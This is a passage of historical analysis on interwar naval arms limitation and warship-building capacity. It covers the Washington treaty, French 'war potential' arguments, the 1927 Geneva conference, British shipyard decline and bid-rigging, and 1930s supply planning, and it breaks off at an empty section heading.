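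A complete stop was also easier to check. The scare of 1909 was partly about work done before keels were laid. Under a treaty that allowed two battleships every three years, a busy turret shop would have proved little, since the work might have been for a permitted ship or an early start on the next one, whereas any new battleship turret would have needed an explanation under a complete ban. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, another of the British naval advisers, made a similar point about the limits on size. He thought a navy could cheat on tonnage, but other governments could easily verify the number of ships.

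The American navy had doubts of its own. Balfour later reported that the Secretary of the Navy had privately seen "holes" in the ten-year holiday very soon after Hughes proposed it. Ministers in London began to suspect that the admirals of both countries were working together to frustrate their governments, and Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary, suggested this in a cable in December. Beatty denied it with "the utmost amazement".

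### How Britain came to build two ships

Japan won the first exception to the halt by refusing to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship already in service that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. Hughes answered that the United States also had ships close to completion. The resulting bargain let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States finish two ships, and Britain build two new ones in exchange for scrapping four older battleships. One exception had led to two more, as the Americans had feared. Balfour told London that the *Mutsu* had destroyed the ten-year holiday, "at least in its original form".

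British industry benefited from the bargain, though it came about more because of Japanese pride than because of the Sheffield firms. The Committee of Imperial Defence, the British government's strategic planning body, favored the bargain because it strengthened the fleet and would reduce unemployment on the Clyde and the Tyne. Balfour sought approval for two ships of 45,000 tons, similar to the four "super-Hoods" Britain had already designed. Hughes refused, and they settled on 35,000 tons.

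In March 1922 the Admiralty's spokesman told the House of Commons that the two ships needed completely new designs and that work would not begin until early 1923. According to Hansard (1922), he expected to spend £721,000 on them in the coming year, instead of £11.8 million on the four super-Hoods. Building two ships every three years would have given the armor and gun makers orders for six or seven ships over the decade, but they got orders for only two, and the industry shrank much as Beatty had predicted.

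### The French case for counting "war potential"

While the naval experts argued about armor mills, Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, explained to the same conference why France could not reduce its army. On 21 November he described Germany's capacity to rearm, including its factories, its war materials and seven million trained soldiers. The 1919 peace treaty had cut the German army to 100,000 men, but Germany still had more people and more industry than France, so French planners did not think armies of equal size would make the two countries equally strong.

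The French called this problem "war potential", meaning whatever a nation could use to enlarge its forces once a war began, such as factories, raw materials and population. Chirouf (1988), in *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930*, identifies it as one of three principles behind French policy, along with putting security before disarmament and covering land, sea and air forces together in a treaty. In 1920 the League of Nations asked governments not to raise their military budgets for two years. The French army staff told its delegates to oppose the idea, partly because a state's power depended on its industry as well as its weapons.

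The League set up a Preparatory Commission for a general disarmament conference. Before the Commission met in 1926, a London newspaper reported that France would reject any scheme that ignored other nations' birth rates, industry and chemical research, according to a March cable in Papers Past. In May the French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, persuaded the Commission to consider basing limits on nations' potential power to arm. Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy supported him. The correspondent quoted in Papers Past's *Disarmament No Nearer* thought Italy did so because it opposed any control of armaments.

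Britain objected that the phrase covered raw materials, factories and the whole population. By September, according to Papers Past's *League of Nations*, France was preparing to modify its demand. A month later the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) carried news from Paris that the Commission had endorsed the French view over British and American opposition. The news was premature, as the Foreign Secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, said in Hansard (1926) that only a military subcommittee had agreed on a report, which had not yet been issued.

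### Why nobody could put it into a treaty

The war had just shown that the French were right about the importance of industry. But to set a limit that accounted for it, the Commission would have had to decide how many soldiers a steelworks was equivalent to, and that depended on how long the next war would last.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 100 divisions and can add 2 a month, while its neighbor has 60 and can add 6 a month. The first country is stronger until the tenth month, when both have 120 divisions, and then the neighbor pulls ahead. A treaty that gave the first country extra divisions to make up for its weaker industry would protect it in a long war, but would also give it a larger advantage in a sudden attack. France was in the first country's position, so it had reason to worry about a long war, while its neighbors had reason to worry about a sudden French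 attack.

Chirouf notes that the French idea of war potential extended to education and ideology, which had no unit of measurement. Even for steel or chemicals, where governments published figures, officials would have had to decide how much of the output an army could use, and how soon. Paul-Boncour himself kept telling the Commission that "you can only limit what is capable of being supervised", a rule that put most war potential beyond any limit.

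Paul-Boncour relied on the same rule to protect the French army's reserves. Conscription had left France with about five million trained men who had returned to civilian life. They were among the easiest wartime resources to count, because the army had trained them. He argued that they were a passing result of the war, that nobody could supervise them, and that limits on weapons would restrain them indirectly. Chirouf finds this unconvincing, since conscription produced new reservists every year and a treaty could have capped the yearly intake. The French defense council refused even to give the League information about them.

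French officials were just as selective when they compared their forces with Germany's. They put German strength at 211,000 by adding 17,000 gendarmes and 94,000 state police to the 100,000 soldiers, but they left their own gendarmes and reservists out of the 384,000 they gave for the French home army. Chirouf concludes that the military and its experts designed the whole approach to shield French forces from disarmament. The record on reserves supports him, though French fear of German industry was real even if the government also exploited it.

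The Commission agreed to include only one narrow form of latent strength. Its definition of armed forces covered police, customs officers, forest guards and any similar organization that a government could send into action without mobilizing it first. This test was workable because inspectors could examine the training, officers and equipment that such a body already had. It also excluded everything that took time to convert, and so nearly everything the French meant by war potential.

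Limiting budgets seemed to avoid the difficulty of comparing different kinds of strength. The French, who had opposed budget limits in 1920, proposed them in 1927, with separate yearly figures for the upkeep, purchase and manufacture of land, sea and air weapons. Other delegates raised France's earlier objections, such as that governments drew up their budgets differently. A budget limit would have restrained the orders that kept a gun factory in business, but not a civilian steelworks or shipyard, however useful that might be in a war.

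The Commission eventually proposed direct limits on warships and military aircraft, but it rejected them for the weapons of armies, even finished ones. An official New Zealand report in Papers Past quotes the resolution, which covered material in service and in stock. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) begins by limiting the average daily number of men in the armed forces and in formations organized on military lines. By then Britain had also agreed to leave trained reserves out of the limits, in return for a French concession on how to limit warships.

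### Merchant ships as reserve cruisers

The naval conference of 1927 dealt with a smaller part of the same problem. Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose numbers the Washington treaty had not capped. Navies had responded to the treaty by building cruisers up to its maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, which Time magazine called a new type of super-cruiser. Britain wanted smaller cruisers of about 7,500 tons, with 6-inch guns.

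Papers Past's *American Proposals*, a cable sent from Washington two days before the conference opened, reports that American officials planned to oppose a 6-inch limit on cruiser guns because guns of that size suited merchant ships. (The cable gives the American preference as 5-inch guns, almost certainly a slip for 8-inch.) The Washington treaty let owners stiffen merchant ships' decks for 6-inch guns, so under such a limit a fast liner could go to war with guns of the same caliber as a regular cruiser's. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet, so arming liners would have given it an advantage even over a navy with the same number of cruisers.

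An 8-inch gun fired a much heavier shell. A cruiser armed with 8-inch guns could probably destroy a converted liner at little risk, and a navy with enough of these cruisers could worry less about how many liners its rival owned. The American navy had other reasons to want large cruisers, particularly the width of the Pacific and its shortage of bases there, so it is hard to say how much weight the delegates gave to merchant ships. In *Thorny Problem*, another cable from that June in Papers Past, the American Admiral Jones says that his country would accept 6-inch guns. Either the delegation had not settled its position or one of the cables was wrong.

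The argument was also weaker than it looked, because a liner would probably have lost to a proper cruiser even if both ships had 6-inch guns. The liner had no armor or fire control, and its high sides made it easy to hit. It was better suited to hunting cargo ships or fighting another armed liner.

The British saw merchant ships mainly as something they had to defend. In 1921 the Committee of Imperial Defence wrote that the number of British cruisers should depend on the length and variety of the routes that brought in food and other supplies, rather than on the number other navies had. By that reasoning, a large merchant fleet gave Britain a claim to more cruisers. William Bridgeman, the minister who led the British delegation, told journalists at Geneva that his country was not seeking superiority. Liners could serve as a naval reserve, but any the navy took for patrol work would stop carrying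 passengers, mail or food.

The Americans answered that naval needs were relative. Time's *International Cruiser Crux* quotes their argument that "there is no such thing as absolute needs". If there were, each country could have announced its own without negotiating. In the same statement, the Americans complained that cruisers of 7,500 tons would give the United States "a woolly-lamb fleet, a kitten fleet". Britain did depend on long sea routes, but cruisers built to protect them could also fight the American navy.

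### What a count of liners would have involved

Merchant ships were far easier to count than war potential. Shipping registers already listed their owners and tonnage, and a large liner is hard to hide. The governments could have agreed on a minimum size and speed and listed the ships that met it without sending inspectors into shipyards.

The choice of measure would have determined which country the count favored. By total tonnage, the United States would have had a large reserve. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Government Owned Merchant Marine* (1925) describes the postwar American merchant fleet as far larger than the country's trade required, and Congress had declared that merchant ships should serve as naval auxiliaries in wartime. But much of that fleet was plain cargo ships, like those from Hog Island, which were too slow for cruiser work. A minimum speed requirement would have excluded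 most of them but kept the British liners.

The list would also have needed frequent revision. By 1930 contracts required American shipping lines to build 68 new ships totaling about 700,000 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *New American Merchant Marine* (1930). The Secretary of the Navy approved each ship's plans with a view to converting it cheaply into a naval auxiliary. A government could improve its reserve this way without breaking the 1922 rule against preparing merchant ships for weapons.

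Even with an agreed list of liners, the delegates would then have had to decide what fraction of a cruiser each one should count as. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Britain had 60 suitable liners and the United States had 10. If each counted as a tenth of a cruiser, the British reserve would equal 6 cruisers and the American reserve 1, so the United States could ask for 5 extra cruisers to compensate. If each counted as half a cruiser, the reserves would equal 30 and 5, and it could ask for 25.

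The value of a liner also depended on the gun limit under negotiation. If cruisers kept their 8-inch guns, an armed liner was worth very little in a fight with one. With a 6-inch limit it was worth more, and the United States had a better case for compensation. Keeping the larger gun was therefore a practical way to deal with merchant ships, since governments would not have to count them or agree on how much each was worth in cruisers. But it meant bigger and more expensive cruisers for everyone, and Britain wanted many cheap ones.

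The British delegates went home in late July to consult the cabinet and returned to Geneva for the last week. The conference ended on 4 August without an agreement. The three governments limited their cruisers in 1930, but they kept a class with 8-inch guns and put no limit on merchant fleets.

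## What happened to shipyards under the building halt, 1922–1935

In 1921, Admiral Beatty warned that ten years without battleship orders would ruin the makers of armor and heavy guns. In March 1933, eleven years into the building halt, the British Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, asked how the country's private arms industry compared with that of 1914. The Principal Supply Officers Committee, which planned Britain's industrial supply for war, described an industry in much the state Beatty had predicted.

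### The arms firms in 1933

The committee reported what was left of each of twelve arms firms from 1914. Miller reproduces the list, which covers makers of shells and rifles as well as naval suppliers.

| Firm in 1914 | Position in March 1933 |
|---|---|
| Vickers | The only firm left that could take large orders of all kinds |
| Armstrong Whitworth | Absorbed by Vickers |
| Cammell Laird | Capacity vastly reduced |
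| Beardmore | Reduced to a nucleus, with small orders for naval guns |
| John Brown | No longer made gun forgings |
| Firth, Hadfield | Small orders for shells only |
| Projectile Company | Practically no orders |
| Birmingham Small Arms | No arms work |
| Coventry Ordnance Works, London Small Arms, Darlington Forge | Out of business |

A companion list named the firms that could still supply the navy. Three of its eleven hull builders (Yarrow, Thornycroft and White) specialized in destroyers and other small ships. The list also included the three armor makers, but only two makers of naval guns and one maker of heavy turrets. The turret maker was Vickers-Armstrongs, formed when Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth merged their arms and shipbuilding businesses. A long strike or a bad fire in its turret shops could have stopped every battleship the country wanted to build.

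According to Hornby (1958), in *Factories and Plant*, an official history of British war production, the lack of capacity to design and make gun mountings had already delayed the *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain. Their triple turrets were new to the Royal Navy, so some of the difficulty may have come from the design. But if the industry struggled with two ships in the mid-1920s, it was not equipped to arm several at once ten years later.

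Hornby also thinks officials tended to underestimate the remaining capacity. Many workshops stood idle but still had part of their equipment, and nobody could say without inspecting each one what it would produce if orders returned. The survey was a better guide to what the firms were doing in 1933 than to what they could have done after a year or two of steady work.

### How the warship builders shared the work

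Between the signing of the Washington treaty and September 1931, Britain's private yards received orders for two battleships, nine cruisers, nineteen destroyers and fifteen submarines. Vickers built twelve of the submarines. The other yards had to compete for what was left while merchant orders were also scarce, and they often bid below cost. John Brown lost £211,000 on 23 orders between 1922 and 1928.

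In 1926 the firms stopped competing for destroyer contracts. Fifteen of them formed the Warshipbuilders' Committee, which met privately in a London hotel and arranged for its members to take turns winning them. They drew the order from a hat and added about 10% to their costs as profit. At the end of 1930 they agreed on a second rota, for cruisers, aircraft carriers and large auxiliary ships.

By then the firms had an elaborate procedure for fixing bids. When the Admiralty invited a firm to bid, the firm told John Barr, an official of the shipbuilding employers' federation, who checked which others had been invited. The firms then met, showed each other their real estimates, averaged them and added 10%. The firm they had chosen to win bid that price, and the others bid higher.

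Eight firms prepared estimates for new machinery for the battleship *Warspite*, and the average was about £407,900. Parsons, the firm chosen to win, would bid £448,700, which was the average plus 10%. John Brown had the lowest estimate, £387,600, but was told to bid £459,000. In a handwritten note, the losing firms were told to "add hundreds" to their round figures, presumably to make the bids look genuine.

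Since the price was based on the average estimate, a firm with low costs still earned more when its turn came. At the *Warspite* price, John Brown would have made £61,100, while Cammell Laird, which had the highest estimate, would have lost £12,100. The winner also paid about 1% of the price into a fund that covered the losing firms' bidding expenses.

Historians disagree about how much the Admiralty knew. Peebles believes that it helped to arrange the destroyer rota, while others believe it knew nothing until a public inquiry in 1935. Miller thinks the relationship changed. In his view, Admiral Chatfield, who ran naval procurement from 1925 to 1928, was probably involved in the first rota, because he had already tried to subsidize the armor makers and wanted to keep "latent strength for some future danger". Members of the later ring, however, used code names for each other and insisted on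 absolute secrecy when they recruited Harland and Wolff in 1930. Much of this is inference, since few of the committee's papers survive and fire has damaged many of those. Still, it is hard to see why the firms would have hidden the later ring so carefully from the Admiralty if it already approved.

The ring worked roughly like a subsidy for shipyards. The navy paid more for each ship, and in return the work reached more yards. John Brown lost almost £10,000 on a pair of destroyers from the first rota but made £87,000 on a pair it built four years later. The ring helped the makers of armor and turrets much less, because destroyers needed neither.

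### Buying yards in order to close them

British shipbuilding as a whole had too many slips. It had added around 200 since 1913, and almost thirty new firms had entered the industry since the war began. In 1930 the larger firms set up National Shipbuilders Security, chaired by the Clyde shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow, to buy surplus yards and put them permanently out of use.

The scheme was voluntary. An owner offered a yard for sale, and Barr, who also coordinated the warship builders' bids, set the price. The company then stripped the yard and resold the land under a covenant that typically barred shipbuilding there for forty years. The 46 firms behind the scheme paid it 1% of the price of every ship they sold. This covered the interest on a £1 million loan arranged through a subsidiary of the Bank of England. By January 1932 the company had removed 82 berths, with a capacity of 491,000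 tons.

The company's first major purchase was Beardmore's warship yard at Dalmuir, near Glasgow, which had thirteen berths and had recently built a cruiser. The company paid £209,000 for the yard, although its scrap value was barely £30,000. The price was high partly because the Bank of England had put £750,000 into Beardmore and wanted some of it back. Miller found no sign that anyone in the negotiations considered whether the navy might need the yard. In 1934 the company bought an even larger yard from Palmers, on the Tyne, which had also built a cruiser in the 1920s.

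Idle yards count as latent capacity because their owners can reopen them when orders return. The covenants were meant to prevent such reopenings. No treaty required Britain to give up these two yards, and their closure did more lasting damage to its hull-building capacity than the treaty's temporary ban on building battleships. The warship builders supported the scheme because fewer yards meant higher prices for those that remained.

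Naval yards lost fewer slips than merchant yards. The Principal Supply Officers Committee counted slips at least 250 feet long in yards it regarded as active. Hornby's figures show that between 1930 and 1934 the number fell from 168 to 158 in naval yards, or about 6%, and from 291 to 224 in merchant yards, or 23%.

The workforce shrank much faster than the number of naval slips.

| Year | Insured shipbuilding and repair workers | In work | Unemployed |
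|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 338,000 | 320,000 | 5% |
| 1932 | 182,000 | 66,000 | 64% |
| 1933 | 169,000 | 67,000 | 60% |
| 1935 | 161,000 | 93,000 | 42% |

Unemployed shipyard workers who stayed in the trade were part of the reserve, because yards could rehire them. There were 116,000 of them in 1932. But the insured workforce was 156,000 smaller than in 1920, so more people had left the trade than were waiting for work in it. The comparison exaggerates the loss a little, because 1920 was a boom year. The figures also don't show how many of those who left were turret fitters or armor platers, the workers Beatty had most feared losing.

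### Treaty, slump and Treasury

The merchant slump began before the treaty. A new cargo steamer of 7,500 tons was worth £258,750 in March 1920 and £82,500 a year later. By the autumn of 1921, before the Washington conference opened, Yarrow had closed its yard for lack of work. Trade recovered somewhat in the later 1920s, then collapsed in the Depression. British yards launched 133,000 tons of merchant ships in 1933, down from more than two million tons in 1920.

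The treaty's most direct effect was to cancel the four super-Hood battlecruisers. Three were to be built on the Clyde, where they would have employed some 18,000 men. The treaty's effect on later battleship orders is harder to estimate. Most of Britain's existing battleships had entered service between 1915 and 1917, and Miller thinks the navy was unlikely to have replaced them before the 1930s. The Admiralty's slow program of 1921 would have added only four or five ships to the two that Britain built.

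The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the shortage of cruiser orders in the 1920s was mostly the Treasury's doing. In 1924 the Admiralty announced a plan that would have required at least 46 new cruisers within ten years. The Treasury estimated that the plan would raise the navy's annual budget by £25 million, or nearly half, by 1928. Winston Churchill, then the finance minister, argued that there was little prospect of war with Japan. After several admirals threatened to resign, the Cabinet agreed to seven cruisers over two years. Only three went to private yards, because the Admiralty had to pay for the state-owned Royal Dockyards whether or not they were busy, so using them was cheaper.

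The Treasury also stopped the Admiralty from paying private firms to keep idle plant. A £5 million fund for naval work was proposed in 1924, but the Treasury cut it by two-thirds and refused to renew it. Peebles records that the Admiralty agreed in 1923 to pay armor makers a maintenance allowance, but capped the total at what three firms would need. In 1925 Chatfield negotiated higher prices for small armor orders and told few people about it. The Treasury protested once the government's auditor found out. The arrangement collapsed after a payment of £60,000 in 1929, a year in which the navy ordered no armor. Balfour had warned that later governments might not pay subsidies, and this is what happened.

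Peebles concludes that the scarcity of naval orders was the main cause of the Clyde warship builders' difficulties until 1931, when merchant orders stopped as well. His best evidence is that these firms did badly even in the later 1920s, when merchant work was relatively plentiful. They had equipped their yards for warships, and building freighters did not earn enough to pay for the equipment. Several survived on what they had earned in the war. Scott's of Greenock, for example, ended 1919 with no bank debt, £104,000 in cash and more than £500,000 in reserves and retained profits. Orders for passenger liners left over from the postwar boom kept the larger yards going until about 1925. Beardmore was the only Clyde warship builder to fail, but Peebles doubts that many of the others would have lasted much longer without rearmament.

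His conclusion applies to a small group of specialized firms. For the industry as a whole, Paxton (2017), in *An examination of the decline of shipbuilding on the North-East Coast*, compares that region with the west of Scotland, firm by firm. Paxton argues that the industry was already declining before the First World War and that the decline worsened between the wars, a period some historians describe as one of stagnation. British yards launched a record total tonnage in 1913, so any decline before then must have been relative to foreign competitors, not in output. Paxton also thinks that National Shipbuilders Security came too late to prevent large losses. If he is right, many of the merchant yards would have closed regardless of any naval treaty.

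The three causes damaged different parts of the industry. The merchant slump emptied most of the slips and drove away most of the workers. Treasury cuts deprived the larger warship yards of orders for cruisers that the treaty allowed. The treaty did most harm to the makers of thick armor and heavy turrets, because almost all their work was for battleships. The Treasury then refused the subsidies that might have preserved these firms. Armor and turrets limited how many battleships Britain could build, so the treaty probably reduced that capacity by more than its share of the lost jobs would suggest.

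### The same years in four countries

British shipbuilders complained in the 1920s that foreign governments treated their own yards better than Britain treated its. Miller notes that Germany, Japan, the United States, Italy and France either subsidized ship construction or modernized their fleets in ways that gave their yards work.

One way to compare the results is to count the yards that began building a cruiser, aircraft carrier or larger warship for their own country's navy between 1923 and 1934. This shows how many yards had recent experience with large hulls, but it leaves out yards that could have built a cruiser but received no order. It also does not measure the capacity to make armor or turrets.

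| | Company yards | Navy yards | Closed by the end of 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| United States | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Britain's latent capacity shrank, but it started so high that Britain still had as many of these yards as the United States and Japan together. The secret rota helped by spreading a few orders over many firms. Three of the eleven company yards (Swan Hunter, Scott's, and Harland and Wolff) began their first cruisers of the period only in 1933 or 1934.

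American capacity shrank in the 1920s and had begun to recover by 1934. The emergency program of 1917–1918 had left so many surplus freighters that American yards built very few ocean-going cargo ships for years afterward. William Cramp & Sons of Philadelphia closed in 1927, soon after delivering five cruisers. That left three private yards with experience of large warships, at Camden in New Jersey, Newport News in Virginia and Quincy in Massachusetts. Camden and Quincy spent much of the 1920s turning two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. No American yard laid the keel of a new cruiser between the signing of the treaty and 1926. The navy then divided its orders between the three firms and its own yards, so that private and navy yards both kept their skills. In 1933 the government put $238 million of public works money, meant to relieve unemployment,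 into 32 new warships.

In Japan, naval capacity held steady and was probably growing by the early 1930s. The navy ordered three classes of four large cruisers each between 1923 and 1931, and it split every class evenly among the same four yards: its own at Yokosuka and Kure, and the private yards of Mitsubishi at Nagasaki and Kawasaki at Kobe. This rota resembled the British one, except that the navy ran it and the orders were regular. The state also supported merchant building. Under a program that began in 1932, it paid shipowners to scrap 400,000 tons of old ships and build 200,000 tons of new ones, which gave yards work in the worst years of the Depression. Of the naval powers that signed at Washington, Japan came closest to what Balfour had feared, a state that maintained its warship plant at public expense.

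Germany was under a much harsher treaty, the Versailles settlement of 1919, which limited its new cruisers to 6,000 tons and its largest warships to 10,000 tons, and banned submarines. It also allowed arms to be made only in factories that the Allies had approved, so unlike the Washington treaty, it limited industrial plant as well as ships. Eight German yards had built dreadnoughts before the war. In the years the table covers, only two yards, the navy yard at Wilhelmshaven and the state-owned Deutsche Werke at Kiel, built any warship as large as a cruiser.

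The other yards kept some of the necessary skills through merchant work. Blohm und Voss in Hamburg and the Weser yard in Bremen built the *Europa* and the *Bremen*, two of the fastest liners in the world, which needed long slips and very powerful turbines. In July 1935 Blohm und Voss laid the keel of the heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper*, although it had built no warship of that size since the First World War.

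German firms preserved their knowledge of submarines by working abroad. In 1922 they set up a design office in the Netherlands, which designed submarines for Turkey, Finland and Spain, and German engineers supervised construction and trials. The yard at Kiel launched Germany's first new submarine on 15 June 1935, three days before Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again. Germany's latent capacity had fallen further than any other country's after 1919, and by 1935 it was growing quickly from that low point.

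## How planners of the 1930s estimated warship output

In the 1930s, officials in Britain, the United States and Japan tried to estimate how many warships their own and foreign industries could deliver in a war. They had more information, particularly about their own countries' firms, than the British officers who misjudged German yards in 1909. Slips and hulls were the easiest things to count, but other things needed to build a warship were usually scarcer.

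### From a war plan to a list of firms

The Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's army, navy and air force, told the Principal Supply Officers Committee which enemy to assume, where the war would be fought and how soon it might start. Miller traces the next steps through the minutes of the committee's Supply Board, a group of senior officers and contract officials. The board listed what the forces would need in such a war, found out which firms could make it, and divided the firms' capacity among the services. Where needs exceeded capacity, the board could report the bottleneck to ministers but could not remove it, because it had no budget.

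In the 1920s British planners had little information to work from. Under the Ten Year Rule, they assumed there would be no major war for a decade. The committee's first estimate of wartime materials, "A Rough Estimate" (1929), covered only the largest shipyards. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and the Chiefs of Staff had reported that Britain's Asian bases were almost undefended. By 1935 officials had detailed records on many kinds of firms, from small shipyards to car makers and chemical works.

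Planners collected this information quietly because the government was still publicly committed to disarmament. Mostly they asked firms to estimate what they could make in an emergency. The answers were weak evidence, since nobody had tested them and the firms wanted orders. They also depended heavily on how much time the firms had. Beardmore would have needed five months to make a single gun carriage for the army, but within eight months it could have been making eight a week. An official who asked only about peak output would not have learned of the initial delay.

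Allocating the firms was often simple. The navy took the shipyards and the army took the rifle makers. Barr and Stroud, which made rangefinders for naval guns and field artillery, had enough capacity for both services as long as the Chiefs of Staff expected to need only a small army.

The hardest case was the Vickers works at Elswick, on the Tyne. The shipbuilding officials wanted nearly all of it for gun mountings, but the army wanted it for armored vehicles and the air force for aircraft. Rear Admiral Charles Forbes, who was responsible for naval procurement, told the board in October 1932 that mountings "had always been a nightmare" and invariably limited the construction of every kind of warship. He thought the navy would need both Elswick and Vickers's other gun works, at Barrow, and would probably also have to give some work to less suitable firms.

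Harold Brown, the navy's chief engineer, led a visit to Vickers to find out what it could actually make. The board then divided both works between the three services and gave the navy first claim on the plant for mountings. It called the agreement provisional because tanks might have to take priority over turrets if the Chiefs of Staff changed their minds and expected a land war. Brown later recalled "an air of unreality" about much of the work done between 1932 and 1934.

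At Lord Weir's engineering works in Glasgow, the navy already used about a third of the capacity for ships' pumps and expected to need twice as much in an emergency. The officials responsible for munitions received another 15% for machining shells, which brought the total to about 82%. The board's inspectors thought the works could also make gun mountings and aircraft engines, but listing it as a possible source of all these products would have counted the same machines several times. The allocations were meant to prevent this, but in September 1934 the munitions committee claimed several hundred firms at once, many of which the board had already assigned to others.

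### What the survey found

In March 1933 Forbes reported that in a war private firms would supply 95% of the navy's hulls, 98% of its engines, 70% of its guns, and all of its armor and gun mountings. Since the First World War the navy had lost only one supplier of hulls and engines, but it had lost two of its five armor makers, two of its four gun makers, and two of its three makers of gun mountings.

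The number of firms is only a rough measure of output, because one large works can replace two small ones. But the pattern matched what Forbes said about mountings, and other evidence supported it too. When the industry made the guns for the *Nelson* and *Rodney* in the 1920s, the forges had to bring back pensioners to teach younger men who had never done such work. By 1935 those ships were nearly ten years old, and British private yards had received no other substantial order for heavy naval guns in the 13 years since the Washington treaty.

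In 1929 the planners' superiors told them to consider only raw materials, to keep the problem simple, and they did not look closely at skilled labor until November 1934. By April 1935 they had lists of riveters, welders, gear cutters and dozens of other trades. Unemployment was still high, but there were far fewer skilled workers than the three services would need if they expanded at the same time. Many of the employed engineers were making cars, and the planners did not intend to move them into arms production before a war.

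Armor was also scarce. In the mid-1930s the Admiralty agreed to pay the three remaining makers a higher price per ton if they kept enough plant to produce up to a combined 18,000 tons a year. A new battleship needed well over 10,000 tons, so this was not enough for two a year, even if none went to cruisers or aircraft carriers. If Britain had doubled its turret output then, the shortage of armor would have wasted most of the gain.

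### Advice from three industrialists

At the end of 1933 the committee brought in three businessmen as secret advisers: Weir, the shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow, and the Sheffield steelmaker Sir Arthur Balfour (not the former prime minister of the same name). All three had worked for the government during the First World War. None ran a specialist warship yard, which may have made them seem more neutral, but all their firms could expect to gain from rearmament.

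The advisers reported in February 1934, nine weeks after their first meeting. They dealt mainly with shells, the most urgent problem, but much of their advice applied to warships too. They wanted the planners to stop listing thousands of possible suppliers and concentrate on 250 to 400 major firms. They also wanted the government to give some of these firms "educational orders", small peacetime contracts for weapons they did not normally make. The first weapons would be slow and expensive to produce, but the firms would learn the work and could expand quickly in a war. The advisers warned that "no mere paper planning" could make up for a weak armaments industry.

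The Supply Board accepted nearly all of this. Its chairman, Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, pointed out that the main difficulty was how little the services were buying. Government factories absorbed almost all of that work, leaving hardly any with which to educate other firms. Educational orders began to appear only in late 1935, and almost all were for products other than ships, especially aircraft engines.

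Lithgow may have acted on what he learned. In July 1934 National Shipbuilders Security, the yard-closing company he chaired, bought the large former naval yard at Walker, on the Tyne, for £125,000. This time it kept the yard ready to reopen at six months' notice. Lithgow told his colleagues that the idle yard would put pressure on owners who were slow to close their own. Miller thinks it more likely that the secret reports had alarmed him. The timing fits Miller's explanation, but no surviving document confirms it.

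Weir became more influential than the other two. In December 1935 he joined the small group of ministers planning rearmament and received a report that most of the Cabinet had not seen. He advised the ministers to let supply officers tell contractors to start work before the financial details were settled. The government adopted this idea in its defense paper of March 1936, promising to avoid "the over-elaboration of financial safeguards". Weir also warned that nobody could be certain whether industry would complete the program.

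### Whether ministers acted too late

By then the planners had been reporting bottlenecks for several years. In early 1934 a committee of service chiefs and senior civil servants had asked for an extra £21 million to repair the navy's worst deficiencies. Neville Chamberlain, the finance minister, cut this to £13 million, and the government decided to approve new construction one year at a time instead of in a five-year plan. In November 1935 the same committee called for at least seven battleships, fifteen cruisers and four aircraft carriers. It doubted that industry could expand the fleet that far by early 1939, even with enough money and political support. It was right, since the first new battleship did not enter service until December 1940.

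Miller concludes that the supply planners did their job fairly well and that the Cabinet failed by not acting on their advice soon enough. As a result, British warships took longer to build and cost more than they needed to.

The historian Keith Neilson, whom Miller cites, has argued that industry rather than money set the pace of naval building, so more spending in 1934 would have achieved little. Miller replies that about 100 slips suitable for warships or liners survived in 1935, with a total capacity of some 750,000 tons, while private yards had built barely 80,000 tons of warships in the previous three years. This reply is not very convincing, because the navy was not short of slips. Miller's better argument is that the 1934 committee was planning five years ahead, which was long enough to enlarge turret shops and armor mills and train people to run them. The naval treaties did not forbid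 any of this.

The ministers had reasons to hesitate. Their advisers disagreed about whether to prepare first against Japan or Germany. The government could not start a new battleship before 1937, so an enlarged turret shop might have stood idle for years at public expense. Voters wanted unemployment benefits restored, and many still supported disarmament. But the government could have paid for plant and training without ordering extra ships, which would have been cheaper and less provocative than building a larger fleet.

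Finance ministers also used the planners' findings to argue that there was little point in funding the services' programs in full, because industry could not complete them on time. This argument treated capacity as fixed, but capacity depended partly on how far the government was willing to disrupt civilian business. After the orders came, British warship tonnage under construction rose from 139,300 in January 1935 to 659,000 in March 1939, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981). These figures are a poor guide to how soon the ships would be finished, because a yard can start a ship long before its turrets are built.

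### The turret shortage and the battleship *Vanguard*

The revolving structure and ammunition hoists of a heavy turret extend several decks below the armored gunhouse, so the makers assembled and tested each turret in a deep pit at their works, then took it apart and sent it to the shipyard. In the late 1930s Britain had enough pits to produce about six turrets a year, which would equip about two of the new battleships at three turrets each.

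Such slow production affected the ships' design. The 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan stayed out. To finish the *King George V* class on time, the Admiralty had to order its guns and mountings before it knew what Japan would do. Changing to 16-inch guns later would have meant new mountings and a long delay. Miller notes that Britain was the only major navy to keep to the 14-inch limit.

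By 1939 the Admiralty wanted more fast battleships than the turret makers could equip, partly to face Japan. Its designers suggested building an extra ship around four old turrets, each with two 15-inch guns. The navy had stored these turrets after taking them from *Courageous* and *Glorious*, two large cruisers it converted into aircraft carriers in the 1920s.

New turrets for one battleship would have taken about half a year of national capacity. The old ones needed only modernizing, including changes that let the guns elevate further and fire farther. Reusing them meant that the navy accepted smaller guns than the 16-inch guns planned for its other new battleships. A foreign observer who knew how many pits Britain had, but not what was in its stores, would have underestimated its output by one ship.

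The Admiralty ordered the ship, the *Vanguard*, in March 1941, and John Brown laid the keel that October, but it did not enter service until 1946. The turrets were already made, but a shortage of labor held up construction because the navy needed shipyard workers more urgently for escorts, aircraft carriers and repairs. The navy also changed the design during construction.

### American plans and the count of slips

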